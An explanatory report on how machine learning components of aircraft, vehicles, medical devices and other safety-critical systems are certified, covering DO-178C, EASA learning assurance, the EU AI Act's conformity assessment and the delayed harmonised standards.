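# Certifying machine learning components of safety-critical systems at design time

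## What does it mean to certify a design, and why is machine learning hard to fit in?

Certification is a formal finding that a product meets stated requirements. Systems whose failure can kill people, such as aircraft, trains, cars and medical devices, go through some version of it before they enter use. At that stage, most of the evidence concerns what the engineers specified and how they built and checked the design. A design-time certificate states, based on such evidence, that a design or the process behind it meets the requirements.

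In machine learning (ML), a program acquires its behaviour from example data instead of from a programmer's instructions. Engineers want to put trained models into certified systems, for example to read runway signs or to suggest a cruising altitude to pilots. They submit for approval an ML component, which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. Aviation has the most detailed rules for approving software, but those rules were developed for programs that people write line by line, and trained models fit them badly.

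### One design, many copies

Thousands of aircraft may be built to one airliner design, and nobody repeats the full examination for each. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the manufacturer's ability to build to that design, and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft that matches the design and is in safe condition. If an unsafe condition is later found in aircraft already in service, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive to correct it. Parts and equipment can also have their own approved designs, which count as design approvals, like the type certificate, under US federal regulations (published online as the eCFR).

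Design approval can be separated from production inspection because the copies are alike. An inspector on the production line only has to check that each aircraft matches the approved design. Software is copied exactly, so production adds almost no variation, but any mistake in the design is present in every aircraft from the first day. A trained model that misreads a certain sign in a certain light will likewise misread it across the whole fleet.

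Whatever the product, a certificate has the same general form. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, write the specification behind it as a triple:

CM = ⟨p, ToC, E⟩

Here p is the claimed property, ToC is the "target of certification", the object claimed to have that property, and E is the procedure for collecting evidence, such as a set of test cases. An authority defines the triple, an accredited laboratory carries out E, and if the results support p, the authority awards the certificate. Each part of the triple limits what the certificate establishes. A proof that version 3 of a program never divides by zero does not show that version 4 never does, or that version 3 computes the right answer.

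### How much evidence is enough

The amount of evidence required depends on how bad a failure could be. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and others, describes how this works in aviation. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen if each were lost. They then assign each failure a severity, from no safety effect to catastrophic. The severity and any protection from the architecture, such as a redundant second system, determine the assurance level, from E for the least serious to A for the most.

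For catastrophic failures there is also a number. The European rules for large aeroplanes, as the training firm Sassofia (2024) reproduces them, put the upper limit at 1 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour on average, one in a billion. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the arithmetic behind it. The objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. Assume that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and each gets a hundredth of the allowance:

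10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The 100 is a round assumption, so the famous figure is a share of a risk budget, not a measurement. It also applies to one failure condition of the installed system, not to a piece of software. Under the same European rules, designers must assume that any single element can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, which already discourages designs that rely on one neural network alone to prevent a crash.

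Engineers can estimate how quickly hardware wears out, but software fails because somebody made a mistake in specifying or writing it, and there is no accepted way to convert the quality of a programming effort into a probability of failure per hour. For software, the assurance level instead sets how rigorous the development must be, on the expectation that a more disciplined process leaves fewer mistakes.

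### How written software earns approval

DO-178C, the standard that US and European regulators accept for airborne software, sets out a process for deriving code from requirements and checking it. For example, a system requirement might be to warn the crew if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with the landing gear up. Developers derive high-level software requirements from it, then low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, then the source code. They record links between all the layers in both directions, so they can trace down to check that every requirement has been implemented and trace up to find code that no requirement called for. Reviewers check each layer against the one above it, and for more critical software, the reviewers can't be the people who wrote it.

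Testing follows the requirements too. The developers write tests from the requirements, run them, and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised, which engineers call structural coverage. How thorough the coverage must be depends on the level:

| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage that DO-178C requires |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition inside a decision changes the outcome by itself |
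| B | Hazardous | Each decision comes out both ways |
| C | Major | Each statement runs at least once |
| D | Minor | None, though tests must cover the high-level requirements |
| E | No safety effect | None |

In the landing-gear example, the decision is "below 500 feet and gear up". One test in which the warning sounds is enough for level C. Level B adds a test in which it stays silent. Level A needs three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them false. If a statement never runs during testing, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody wanted. Engineers trust the measure because a gap in coverage points to a particular line, and somebody has to explain it.

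DO-178C gives developers a list of objectives to meet, while the quantitative safety threshold applies to the aircraft's failure conditions. Whether meeting the objectives makes software good enough for a threshold of one in a billion is a matter of experience and engineering judgement. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for statistical certification of AI, therefore reads too much into DO-178 when it cites the standard as proof that complex systems can meet verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds.

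### What breaks when behaviour comes from data

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel show where a trained model does not fit these rules. They built a neural network that finds airport signs in pictures from a camera on the aircraft, and considered the same network in three installations. If it only reads signs aloud to a pilot who can see them anyway, a failure is minor and level D applies. If it can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, level C applies. If an autonomous aircraft steers by the signs it finds, level B or A applies.

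Dmitriev and colleagues required their network to recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels high and to reach an average precision above 95%. These requirements don't specify how a picture of a sign differs, pixel by pixel, from a picture of anything else. The network learns that from its training images, so part of the specification is in the data. The team acknowledged this and treated the training set as part of the high-level requirements, which people then reviewed. This is sensible, but a network that reproduced a flaw in the data would still meet its specification. Engineers therefore still need a statement of intent, independent of the data, against which to judge the data. When the team's network fell short in early tests, the usual causes were such flaws in the data, namely too few images of some condition and faulty labels marking where a sign was.

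Traceability fails next. A neural network is a long chain of simple sums. Each unit in a layer computes

y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, φ is a fixed function, and training sets the weights w and the offset b. A developer can trace the code that performs these sums to a requirement to perform them. Nobody can trace the value of w₁ to a requirement about signs, because no person chose it and it takes part in recognising everything that the network recognises. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) puts the point in the terms of DO-178C: between requirements and code there is no low-level design to review.

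Coverage then loses its value as a warning. The program performs the same calculations for every picture, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. An untrained network with random weights would reach the same score on the same picture. Cofer (2023) notes in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that full coverage of a network does not reveal unintended behaviour, missing requirements or a shortage of data, which the measure was meant to reveal. Researchers have proposed substitutes that count which units switch on during testing. Dmitriev and colleagues regard these only as candidates because no one has established which score would correspond to which assurance level.

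Some writers add that ML is non-deterministic, but this is true only of some models. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* argues that a fixed model can give different outputs for identical inputs, as language models do when they pick each word partly at random. The sign reader has fixed weights and no random step, so it always gives the same output for the same input. Bezzecchi and colleagues say of ML outputs in general that they are "neither random nor unpredictable". Chance enters mainly during training. The problem with a trained network in operation is that a correct answer on one input is weak evidence about the next. A tester who tries the landing-gear warning at 300 feet can see from the code that it will behave the same way at 299 feet, but a network's weights don't give the tester that assurance about a slightly different picture.

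For the level D installation, Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a workflow adapted to ML can meet all the DO-178C objectives. This result is modest because level D treats software as a black box and so does not require the evidence that a network cannot supply. The final synthetic data set had only 500 images, 30% of which were used for testing, plus 50 real ones taken from online videos. The reported precision of over 99% probably overstates the network's performance, because the team alternated between testing and retraining until it passed. From level C upwards, they found that structural coverage and low-level requirements were the obstacles. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports later demonstrations of compatibility up to level C for selected applications, including runway signs. It also points out that ML teams' habit of looping between data, training and tests fits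 poorly with aviation standards, which call for documents to pass through a series of gates.

### The Statement of Concerns

The aviation industry agreed on these gaps early. In 2019 two standards bodies, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on AI. In April 2021 the committee published SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns*, which assesses whether each of the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware can accommodate a typical ML development. Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that the committee found these standards inadequate and concluded that the industry needs new means of compliance.

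An industry research project had raised similar points in 2020, but the Statement was the first list backed by a consensus of the committee that would have to write the new rules. In Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary, its concerns include requirements and traceability, whether the training data are sufficient, how to minimise unintended behaviour, how far designers and users can interpret what a model does, and how to connect a component with statistical error rates to conventional systems designed for definite answers. Both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have endorsed this assessment. Delseny and colleagues make the same complaint about ISO 26262 for road vehicles and EN 50128 for railways, neither of which provides for activities such as collecting data and training a model.

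The committee has taken longer to agree on a remedy. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA, the committee's follow-up standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, was due in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The standard's first issue goes no higher than level C and leaves out information security.

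### Training, inference and frozen models

The problem is more tractable if training, in which an algorithm sets the weights, is separated from inference, in which the finished model processes new inputs. Training usually happens on powerful computers on the ground, with tools that would never qualify for an aircraft, while inference happens on a small avionics computer. Once training is over, the code that performs inference is ordinary software. Following DO-178C can establish that this code multiplies and adds correctly, but not that the weights are right. Moving the model from one computer to the other can also alter its outputs slightly, because the language, hardware or numerical precision may change. EASA's guidance therefore expects applicants to document every such conversion and show that it does not degrade the model.

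The other distinction is between frozen models, which keep the parameters they had when the regulator approved them, and adaptive models, which go on learning from the data they receive in use. The FAA calls these "learned" and "learning" AI and plans to approve learned models first. EASA's guidance and the draft standard likewise start with models that finish learning before they enter service. This is because a type certificate assumes that all copies are the same. Ten aircraft with adaptive models would soon carry ten different models, none of them the one the regulator examined. Freezing a model keeps the copies the same, but it does not solve the problems of coverage and traceability, and the sign reader that ran into trouble at level C was frozen throughout.

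### Certifying the process or the product

DO-178C includes tests of the finished program, but it relies heavily on evidence that the developers planned, traced and reviewed their work. This evidence is needed because no feasible amount of testing could directly show a failure rate of one per billion hours. EASA and the standards committee extend the same approach to ML as learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to find and correct errors in the learning process. However, the inference from a careful process to a safe product rests on decades of experience with written code, and nobody has comparable experience with training runs.

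Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has raised this kind of objection: it is concerned that the draft standard emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed artefact. The agency has told industry which characteristics it would look for in the model itself: how closely its outputs match the expected ones, how large its statistical error is and with what confidence, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. Applicants would set requirements in these terms and then show that the deployed system meets them.

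An earlier FAA initiative, begun in 2016, went further and tried to reduce certification to three "overarching properties". Intent means that the defined functions are correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour. Correctness means that the implementation performs those functions under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation not required by the intended behaviour has no unacceptable effect on safety. Delseny and colleagues consider these properties too abstract to apply without refinement, although the scheme seems to suit ML because it prescribes no development method. The earlier difficulties with neural networks also remain. Intent is hard to establish when much of the specification is a set of images. Innocuity requires developers to identify the superfluous parts of the implementation, but every weight in a network contributes to both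 wanted and unwanted behaviour. In 2023, Cofer thought that developers could justify the absence of unintended behaviour for small networks with a few numerical inputs of known range, but not yet for networks that process images.

Anisetti and colleagues propose certifying both, with a separate triple for each of the training data, the training process and the resulting model. They tried this on a malware detector that was supposed to be robust against an attacker who disguises malicious programs. The data passed because a check found no planted samples. The process failed because the developers had used neither of the two hardening techniques that the certificate required. The model also failed, catching none of the disguised samples when it needed to catch more than 95%. Anisetti and colleagues attribute the model's failure to the missing techniques, which is plausible, but they did not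 retrain the detector with those techniques to confirm it. The process check and the product check agreed in this case. A certificate for the training data alone would have been accurate even though the detector missed every disguised sample in the test.

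## Who issues the certificates, and what do they legally mean?

In Anisetti and colleagues' scheme, an authority defines the property and awards the certificate. In law, that authority may be a government agency, a private inspection company with state approval, or the manufacturer itself. Legal regimes also differ on whether the decision comes before or after sale, what evidence it is based on, and what the certificate holder may do afterwards.

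| Regime | Who decides | When | Main evidence | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, sensitive uses such as hiring | Usually the company itself | Before sale | Technical documentation and quality management system | The company may sell across the EU |
| EU AI Act, AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever decides under the product's own law, often an independent body | Before sale | The same, added to the product's file | One assessment covers both laws |
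| Aircraft, EU | EASA | Before service | Compliance with aviation requirements | Type certificate for the design |
| Road vehicles, UN rules | A national approval authority | Before sale | Tests and, for automated driving, an assurance case | Other countries that apply the rule accept the approval |
| Road vehicles, US | The manufacturer | Before sale, with government checks afterwards | The manufacturer's own tests | Sale is lawful, but recalls and lawsuits remain possible |
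| Medical devices, US | Food and Drug Administration | Before sale | Usually a comparison with an earlier device | The company may market the device |
| Ships | A classification society, often acting for a government | Before service, then at regular surveys | Review of plans, and inspections | Class certificate, which insurers normally require |
| Nuclear plants | The national regulator | Before operation | Safety analysis of the whole plant | Licence, with the operator still responsible |

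### Self-assessment and independent bodies under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that can make a system high-risk, among them biometric identification, hiring and law enforcement. Annex I lists existing product laws. An AI system under one of those laws is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or the product itself, and the law requires an independent check before sale.

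In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the "digital omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Act now defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not qualify unless its failure would be dangerous.

Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a high-risk system on the market. It must meet technical requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it must have a quality management system. The provider demonstrates both through a procedure called conformity assessment.

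For most Annex III uses, the provider does the assessment itself, with no outside review required. It checks its documentation and quality management against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. Providers of biometric systems, however, need an independent assessor, called a notified body, unless they have applied harmonised standards. These are European technical standards that the European Commission has formally recognised.

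An AI component in a medical device or a lift is assessed under the procedure in that product's own law, and the same assessment covers the AI requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it has followed harmonised standards. The omnibus keeps this option for products that contain AI, but only if harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, cover all of the Act's technical requirements.

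### The missing standards

A harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity: authorities must treat a system that follows the standard as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. The presumption applies only once the standard has been cited in the EU's Official Journal, so publication by a standards body is not enough. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials check whether the standard accurately reflects the law before it is cited.

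Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published standards and related documents from the European committee on AI, and 35 in development. Only one, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has been cited for the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026 and that it gained its legal effect on 14 October.

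In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. Official sources give different dates for the second deadline. A Council of the EU presentation gives August 2026, while the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives August 2025. The standards bodies missed both deadlines. The draft risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives a planned publication date of January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard, and its *prEN 18229-1* gives May 2027 for the logging standard.

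EN 18286, the only standard cited so far, concerns how a company organises its work. The Act places quality management among the provider's duties, separately from the technical requirements for the system. A product manufacturer that wants to avoid a notified body needs standards for all the technical requirements, and EN 18286 covers none of them. For cybersecurity there is another path, because a high-risk system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers them.

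The people writing these standards therefore decide much of what the law will mean in practice. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Because the standards were late, the EU also postponed the high-risk rules. Under the final text of the omnibus, the rules apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The new dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again.

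A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date may keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption could last for many years for a frozen machine learning model in a long-lived product, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### A trial with a published catalogue

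While they wait for standards, companies can use assessment catalogues published by research institutes and inspection companies. The one from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, is a detailed questionnaire covering fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) applied it to an art installation in which a film changes course according to the viewer's facial expression. The catalogue structured their work but was cumbersome and slow to use. Nobody still maintained the installation's emotion-recognition model, so the team could record its faults but not correct them.

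For a second trial, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt the model so that they could improve it. Their copy of the original sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise and was right 54% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Further tests showed that it gave its answers only about 27% confidence. The team also measured entropy, which shows how widely a model spreads its confidence:

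H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

where each p is the confidence in one of the four emotions. A model with no preference at all gives each emotion 25% and scores ln 4, or about 1.386. This one scored 1.38. The figure may partly reflect the old training method, which did not teach the model to treat its outputs as probabilities. Either way, the accuracy figure alone gave no hint of it.

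The team then trained a larger network on more images and added labels for apparent gender, race and age. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the assessment's minimum of 60%, although the mix of test images was different. Confidence rose to 78.7%, which the team counted as a gain in reliability. But if both figures cover the same images, the new model is overconfident by about ten percentage points. In a safety-critical system, that gap would need an explanation.

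The model also passed on fairness. Its accuracy ranged from 62% to almost 70% across three racial groups, but fell to 46% for people aged 70 and over. The team accepted this because they could not find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. They acknowledged that the problem would have to be fixed before the model could be certified for other uses. The pass therefore depends heavily on the stated use, and a buyer who saw only the word "fair" would not know that the model is less accurate for older people.

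The assessment covered two of the six dimensions, but not safety and security. It also had no legal force, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard. Emotion recognition belongs to the Act's biometric category, so once the rules apply, a provider without harmonised standards will need a notified body, regardless of its score on its own questionnaire.

### How Article 108 sends aviation to its own regulator

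Little of this procedure applies to aircraft. Section A of the AI Act's Annex I lists product laws that apply together with the Act, including those for medical devices. Section B covers sectors with their own approval systems, such as aviation, road vehicles, railways and marine equipment, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to them directly. The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

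Article 108 links the AI Act to aviation by amending the EU's main aviation regulation. When the Commission adopts detailed aviation rules that concern AI safety components, it must take the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into account. The omnibus extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, and the amendments have applied since 27 July 2026. They leave aviation's existing authorities and procedures in place. The manufacturer of an aircraft with a runway-sign reader therefore applies to EASA rather than to a notified body under the AI Act. EASA has already proposed rules on AI.

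How much of the AI Act carries over into aviation rules depends on what "take into account" requires. The wording for machinery is stricter. The Commission must ensure that new machinery rules reflect the relevant requirements, and those rules must apply by 2 August 2028. The aviation clause has no such deadline and leaves more room for adaptation. This is defensible, since aviation already has strict requirements for safety-critical software. Still, a statement that an aircraft component "complies with the AI Act" would mean little, because the component's legal standing comes from the aviation approval.

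### Approving cars before sale, or recalling them afterwards

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a new vehicle model needs type approval. The manufacturer submits the design and sample vehicles to a national authority, which checks them against UN regulations. Countries that apply the same regulation accept each other's approvals, so one approval lets the manufacturer sell the model in many countries.

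On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems. It adopted two instruments because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation 185, the type-approval version, covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules. The parallel Global Technical Regulation is open to countries without type approval, including the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists its main requirements as a safety management system within the company; tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads; an assurance case for the whole driving task; and monitoring after sale.

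The system must match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). There is no single number to meet. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the assurance case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, makes the same point about the technical regulation.

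This suits trained models, since no fixed set of track tests could cover the situations a driverless car will meet. It also makes approval depend on how well the authority can judge a long technical argument written by a company that knows the system far better than the authority does. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the advocacy director of the FIA, the motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

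Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to take effect about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits the type-approval version, because the treaty underlying that version gives governments six months to object.

In the United States, by contrast, the manufacturer itself certifies under a 1966 law that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve models before sale. It tests some vehicles already on the market, investigates defects and can order recalls. Compliance with a standard does not protect the manufacturer from lawsuits.

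The federal standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and none sets a general test of how well an automated system drives. A car with conventional controls and a new driving model can therefore go on sale without any federal official examining the model. The United States supported the new UN rules, according to UN News. Adopting them at home would be awkward because US law requires vehicle safety standards to be stated in objective terms, so that anyone can check whether a vehicle passes, and whether an assurance case is convincing is a matter of judgement.

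### Medical devices in the United States

For medical devices, the US government does decide before sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers three main routes. For most AI devices, the manufacturer shows "substantial equivalence" to a device already lawfully on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through a classification procedure called De Novo. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in mid-2025 and was growing by more than 200 a year. Roughly three quarters of the entries were for radiology.

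The usual evidence for an image-reading device is a test on stored scans. The manufacturer runs the frozen model on images from past patients and compares its outputs with expert readings or later diagnoses. It reports sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the model flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it does not flag. For some devices, doctors also read the same cases with and without the software. Such tests are inexpensive and repeatable, but few show whether patients fare better or how doctors behave once they are used to the tool.

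Substantial equivalence is also a relative finding. The new device must be as safe and effective as its predecessor, which may itself have entered the market by comparison with an older device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let patients sue over a device that had gone through the equivalence route, partly because that review had not independently established that the design was safe. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that full premarket approval blocks many such claims. The makers of two devices lawfully on sale after FDA review can therefore face very different liability.

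In the EU, a notified body assesses most medical AI. Autischer and colleagues mention ChestLink, a program approved there to report on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to products in August 2028, the same assessment will also have to cover those rules.

### Ships and nuclear plants

Ships get their certificates largely from private organisations. Classification societies such as Lloyd's Register and DNV write technical rules, review a ship's plans against them and survey the ship throughout its life. The shipowner or shipyard pays them. Insurers normally insist on a class certificate, and many governments authorise the same societies to carry out inspections that international law requires. DNV has published a recommended practice for assuring AI-enabled systems. International law is further behind. Under a schedule from 2025, the International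 Maritime Organization planned a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2026 and a binding one from 2032.

Nuclear regulators license a plant and its operator, so no certificate held by the supplier of an ML component is enough to permit its use. The operator must show that the plant remains safe with the component installed, and it stays responsible afterwards. In 2024 the British, American and Canadian regulators jointly published principles for AI in nuclear applications, but these are guidance and don't replace existing rules. For a component that could affect reactor safety, an operator must still meet requirements written for conventional control systems, which raises the same difficulties that Dmitriev and colleagues met in aviation.

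### Should the law contain a number?

*Bounding the Black Box*, the proposal for statistical certification of AI, criticises the AI Act and similar general frameworks because none of them states acceptable risk as a number. The criticism is accurate. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and an acceptable remaining risk. It also requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance, but the provider chooses them. In the emotion-recognition trial, a 60% minimum was enough to pass on reliability, and the Act does not specify whether that figure is too low or too high.

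A single failure-rate limit in a general law would not work, though. Different systems need different units, such as flight hours, kilometres or scans, and the acceptable rate depends on what each failure does. Suppose a network on an aircraft receives ten camera images a second, or 36,000 an hour. If one misread image could cause a crash, a limit of one crash per billion flight hours would allow one misreading in 3.6 × 10¹³ images. If the aircraft acts only when many images in a row agree, the network can be wrong far more often, depending on how strongly its errors cluster. Aviation engineers can set such limits because they know the aircraft and have an agreed risk budget to divide, but the drafters of a law that also covers hiring software have no specific system to analyse and no agreed budget.

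Leaving numbers to sector rules makes sense where a sector has a regulator, accident records and an agreed unit of exposure. Even there, the number may not apply to the model itself, as in aviation. The case is much weaker for most Annex III uses, where the provider picks the threshold, runs the test and signs the declaration, and often no sector regulator has set a figure to compare the threshold with. Harmonised standards could limit the provider's freedom by fixing metrics and minimum values for particular uses, but the standard on quality management does not.

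## How is the process of training a model certified?

Under DO-178C, a reviewer can inspect the output of every step between a requirement and the code. In machine learning, a training run replaces most of those steps, and nobody can review the millions of small adjustments it makes to the model. Learning assurance therefore checks the data that go into the run and the model that comes out.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from system requirements to code, and the right arm runs up from tests of the code to tests of the whole system. In a March 2020 report, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine vision for aircraft, turned the V into a W. In the first half of the W, engineers work from the component's requirements through data and training to a model, then check the model against the requirements. In the second half, they convert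 the model into aircraft software and hardware and test the result. EASA expected the W to be a "key enabler" for approving ML in safety-critical systems.

EASA's concept paper (second issue, March 2024) sets out the evidence the agency expects throughout the process. It sorts applications into AI levels by how people and the machine share the work. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, and at Level 2 the two work as a team. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, so a system that only informs pilots is at Level 1 whether its failure would be minor or major.

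### Requirements and data

One example is the airport-sign reader that Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built. Before anyone collects data, the developers define the boundary of the ML component, which includes the network and the code that crops and scales the camera image. They then write requirements for the component's function, performance and operating conditions. The evidence at this step is the requirements and a record that someone checked them for correctness and completeness.

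Suppose a network is required to find 95% of all signs, and 4% of the signs are "do not enter" signs. The network could miss every "do not enter" sign and still pass by finding the other 96%. If the aircraft brakes at those signs, they need their own requirement, which the developers can only know from the aircraft's safety assessment.

Data management comes next. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of EASA's objectives, applicants must define quality requirements for their data, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and then verify that the data meet them. They must also document the whole pipeline so that an auditor can trace a model version back through its training run to the raw data. The same records help engineers find out whether a bad batch of labels caused a model's errors.

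Completeness is hard to achieve. If engineers describe each picture by five conditions, such as light, weather, distance, viewing angle and type of sign, and divide each condition into four ranges, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The sign reader's final synthetic data set had 500 images, so it would cover fewer than half of the combinations even if every image showed a different one. Developers can argue that some combinations don't matter, but they have to write the argument down so that an assessor can challenge it. EASA (2026) sponsored a research project, MLEAP, on methods for judging completeness, generalisation and robustness, and considers these topics central to making the approach practicable.

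The developers also divide the data into three sets. They fit the weights to the training set, compare designs on the validation set and keep the test set for the final measurement. Related pictures have to stay in the same set. A camera taking ten pictures a second produces 100 nearly identical pictures of a sign during a ten-second approach. If the developers shuffle these at random, near copies of the test pictures end up in the training set, and the test partly measures how well the model memorized its training data. The developers can avoid this by assigning each approach, or better still each airport, to a single set.

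### Training, and checking what the model learned

Developers record the network's architecture, the learning algorithm, its settings and the error measure that training should reduce. Training twice with the same settings rarely gives the same weights, because the initial weights and the order of the data are usually random. EASA's concept paper therefore includes an objective that the learning algorithm be stable, meaning that small changes in the training data or the starting point should not produce a very different model. Repeated runs can provide evidence of this stability. If ten runs end with error rates between 3.8% and 4.2%, the training process is probably sound. But if one of the ten ends at 15% while the rest end near 4%, the developers need to find out why before they submit any of the resulting models.

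Training also depends on large software libraries and processors that were not developed to aviation standards. EASA requires applicants to identify this environment. If they want credit for it, they must also qualify it, which means showing that it is dependable enough for its role. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the preferred approach is to rely on the training environment as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model. Similarly, under EASA's approach, an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may not need qualification if its users fully and independently verify its outputs. Testing the finished model works well for detecting a library fault that ruins the weights, because the model then performs badly. A fault that affects only rare inputs could go undetected, since the tests may contain none of them.

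The developers must next show that the model generalises, in other words that it performs about as well on new data as on the data they used to assess it. EASA wants a quantified bound on the difference. Such a bound has the form

P(|E_new − E_seen| < ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where E_seen is the error on the assessment data, E_new is the expected error on new data from the same source, ε is the permitted gap and δ is the accepted chance that the claim fails. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the developers accept one chance in a thousand that the two errors differ by a percentage point or more. For large networks, it is difficult to calculate a gap small enough to be useful. The words "from the same source" matter just as much, because the bound does not cover an airport with a style of sign that the data never included.

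The trained model has to be stable too, in a different sense from the learning algorithm. A slight change in the input x, such as sensor noise, should change the output f(x) only slightly:

if ‖x − x′‖ < α, then ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ < β

No sign reader can be stable on every input. As the aircraft approaches a sign, the output has to switch from "no sign" to "sign" at some point, and near that point a change in a few pixels can change the output. Applicants therefore need to state where they can tolerate instability, for example on signs less than 10 pixels high, the height at which Dmitriev and colleagues' requirement begins. EASA treats robustness separately, as performance under adverse conditions such as glare or a dirty lens. Engineers test both properties with deliberately altered inputs, and for some networks they can add a mathematical proof.

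EASA also expects developers to understand the model well enough to debug it and to justify its behaviour to an assessor. One technique is a heat map showing which parts of a picture most influenced an answer. If the sign reader responded mainly to the grass around a sign, the map could reveal this even when the answer was right. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk when a model's inner workings are partly unexplained, as they are for most image networks.

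### Moving the model onto the aircraft

Up to this point the model has run only on the developers' computers. An avionics processor may store weights as 8-bit whole numbers to save memory and time. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the processor might hold only multiples of 1/127, so a weight of 0.7431 becomes 94/127, or about 0.7402. An error of 0.003 is harmless by itself, but such errors can add up because a network multiplies thousands of weights by their inputs, sums the results, and passes the sums from layer to layer. The applicant therefore has to show that the converted model still behaves like the trained one.

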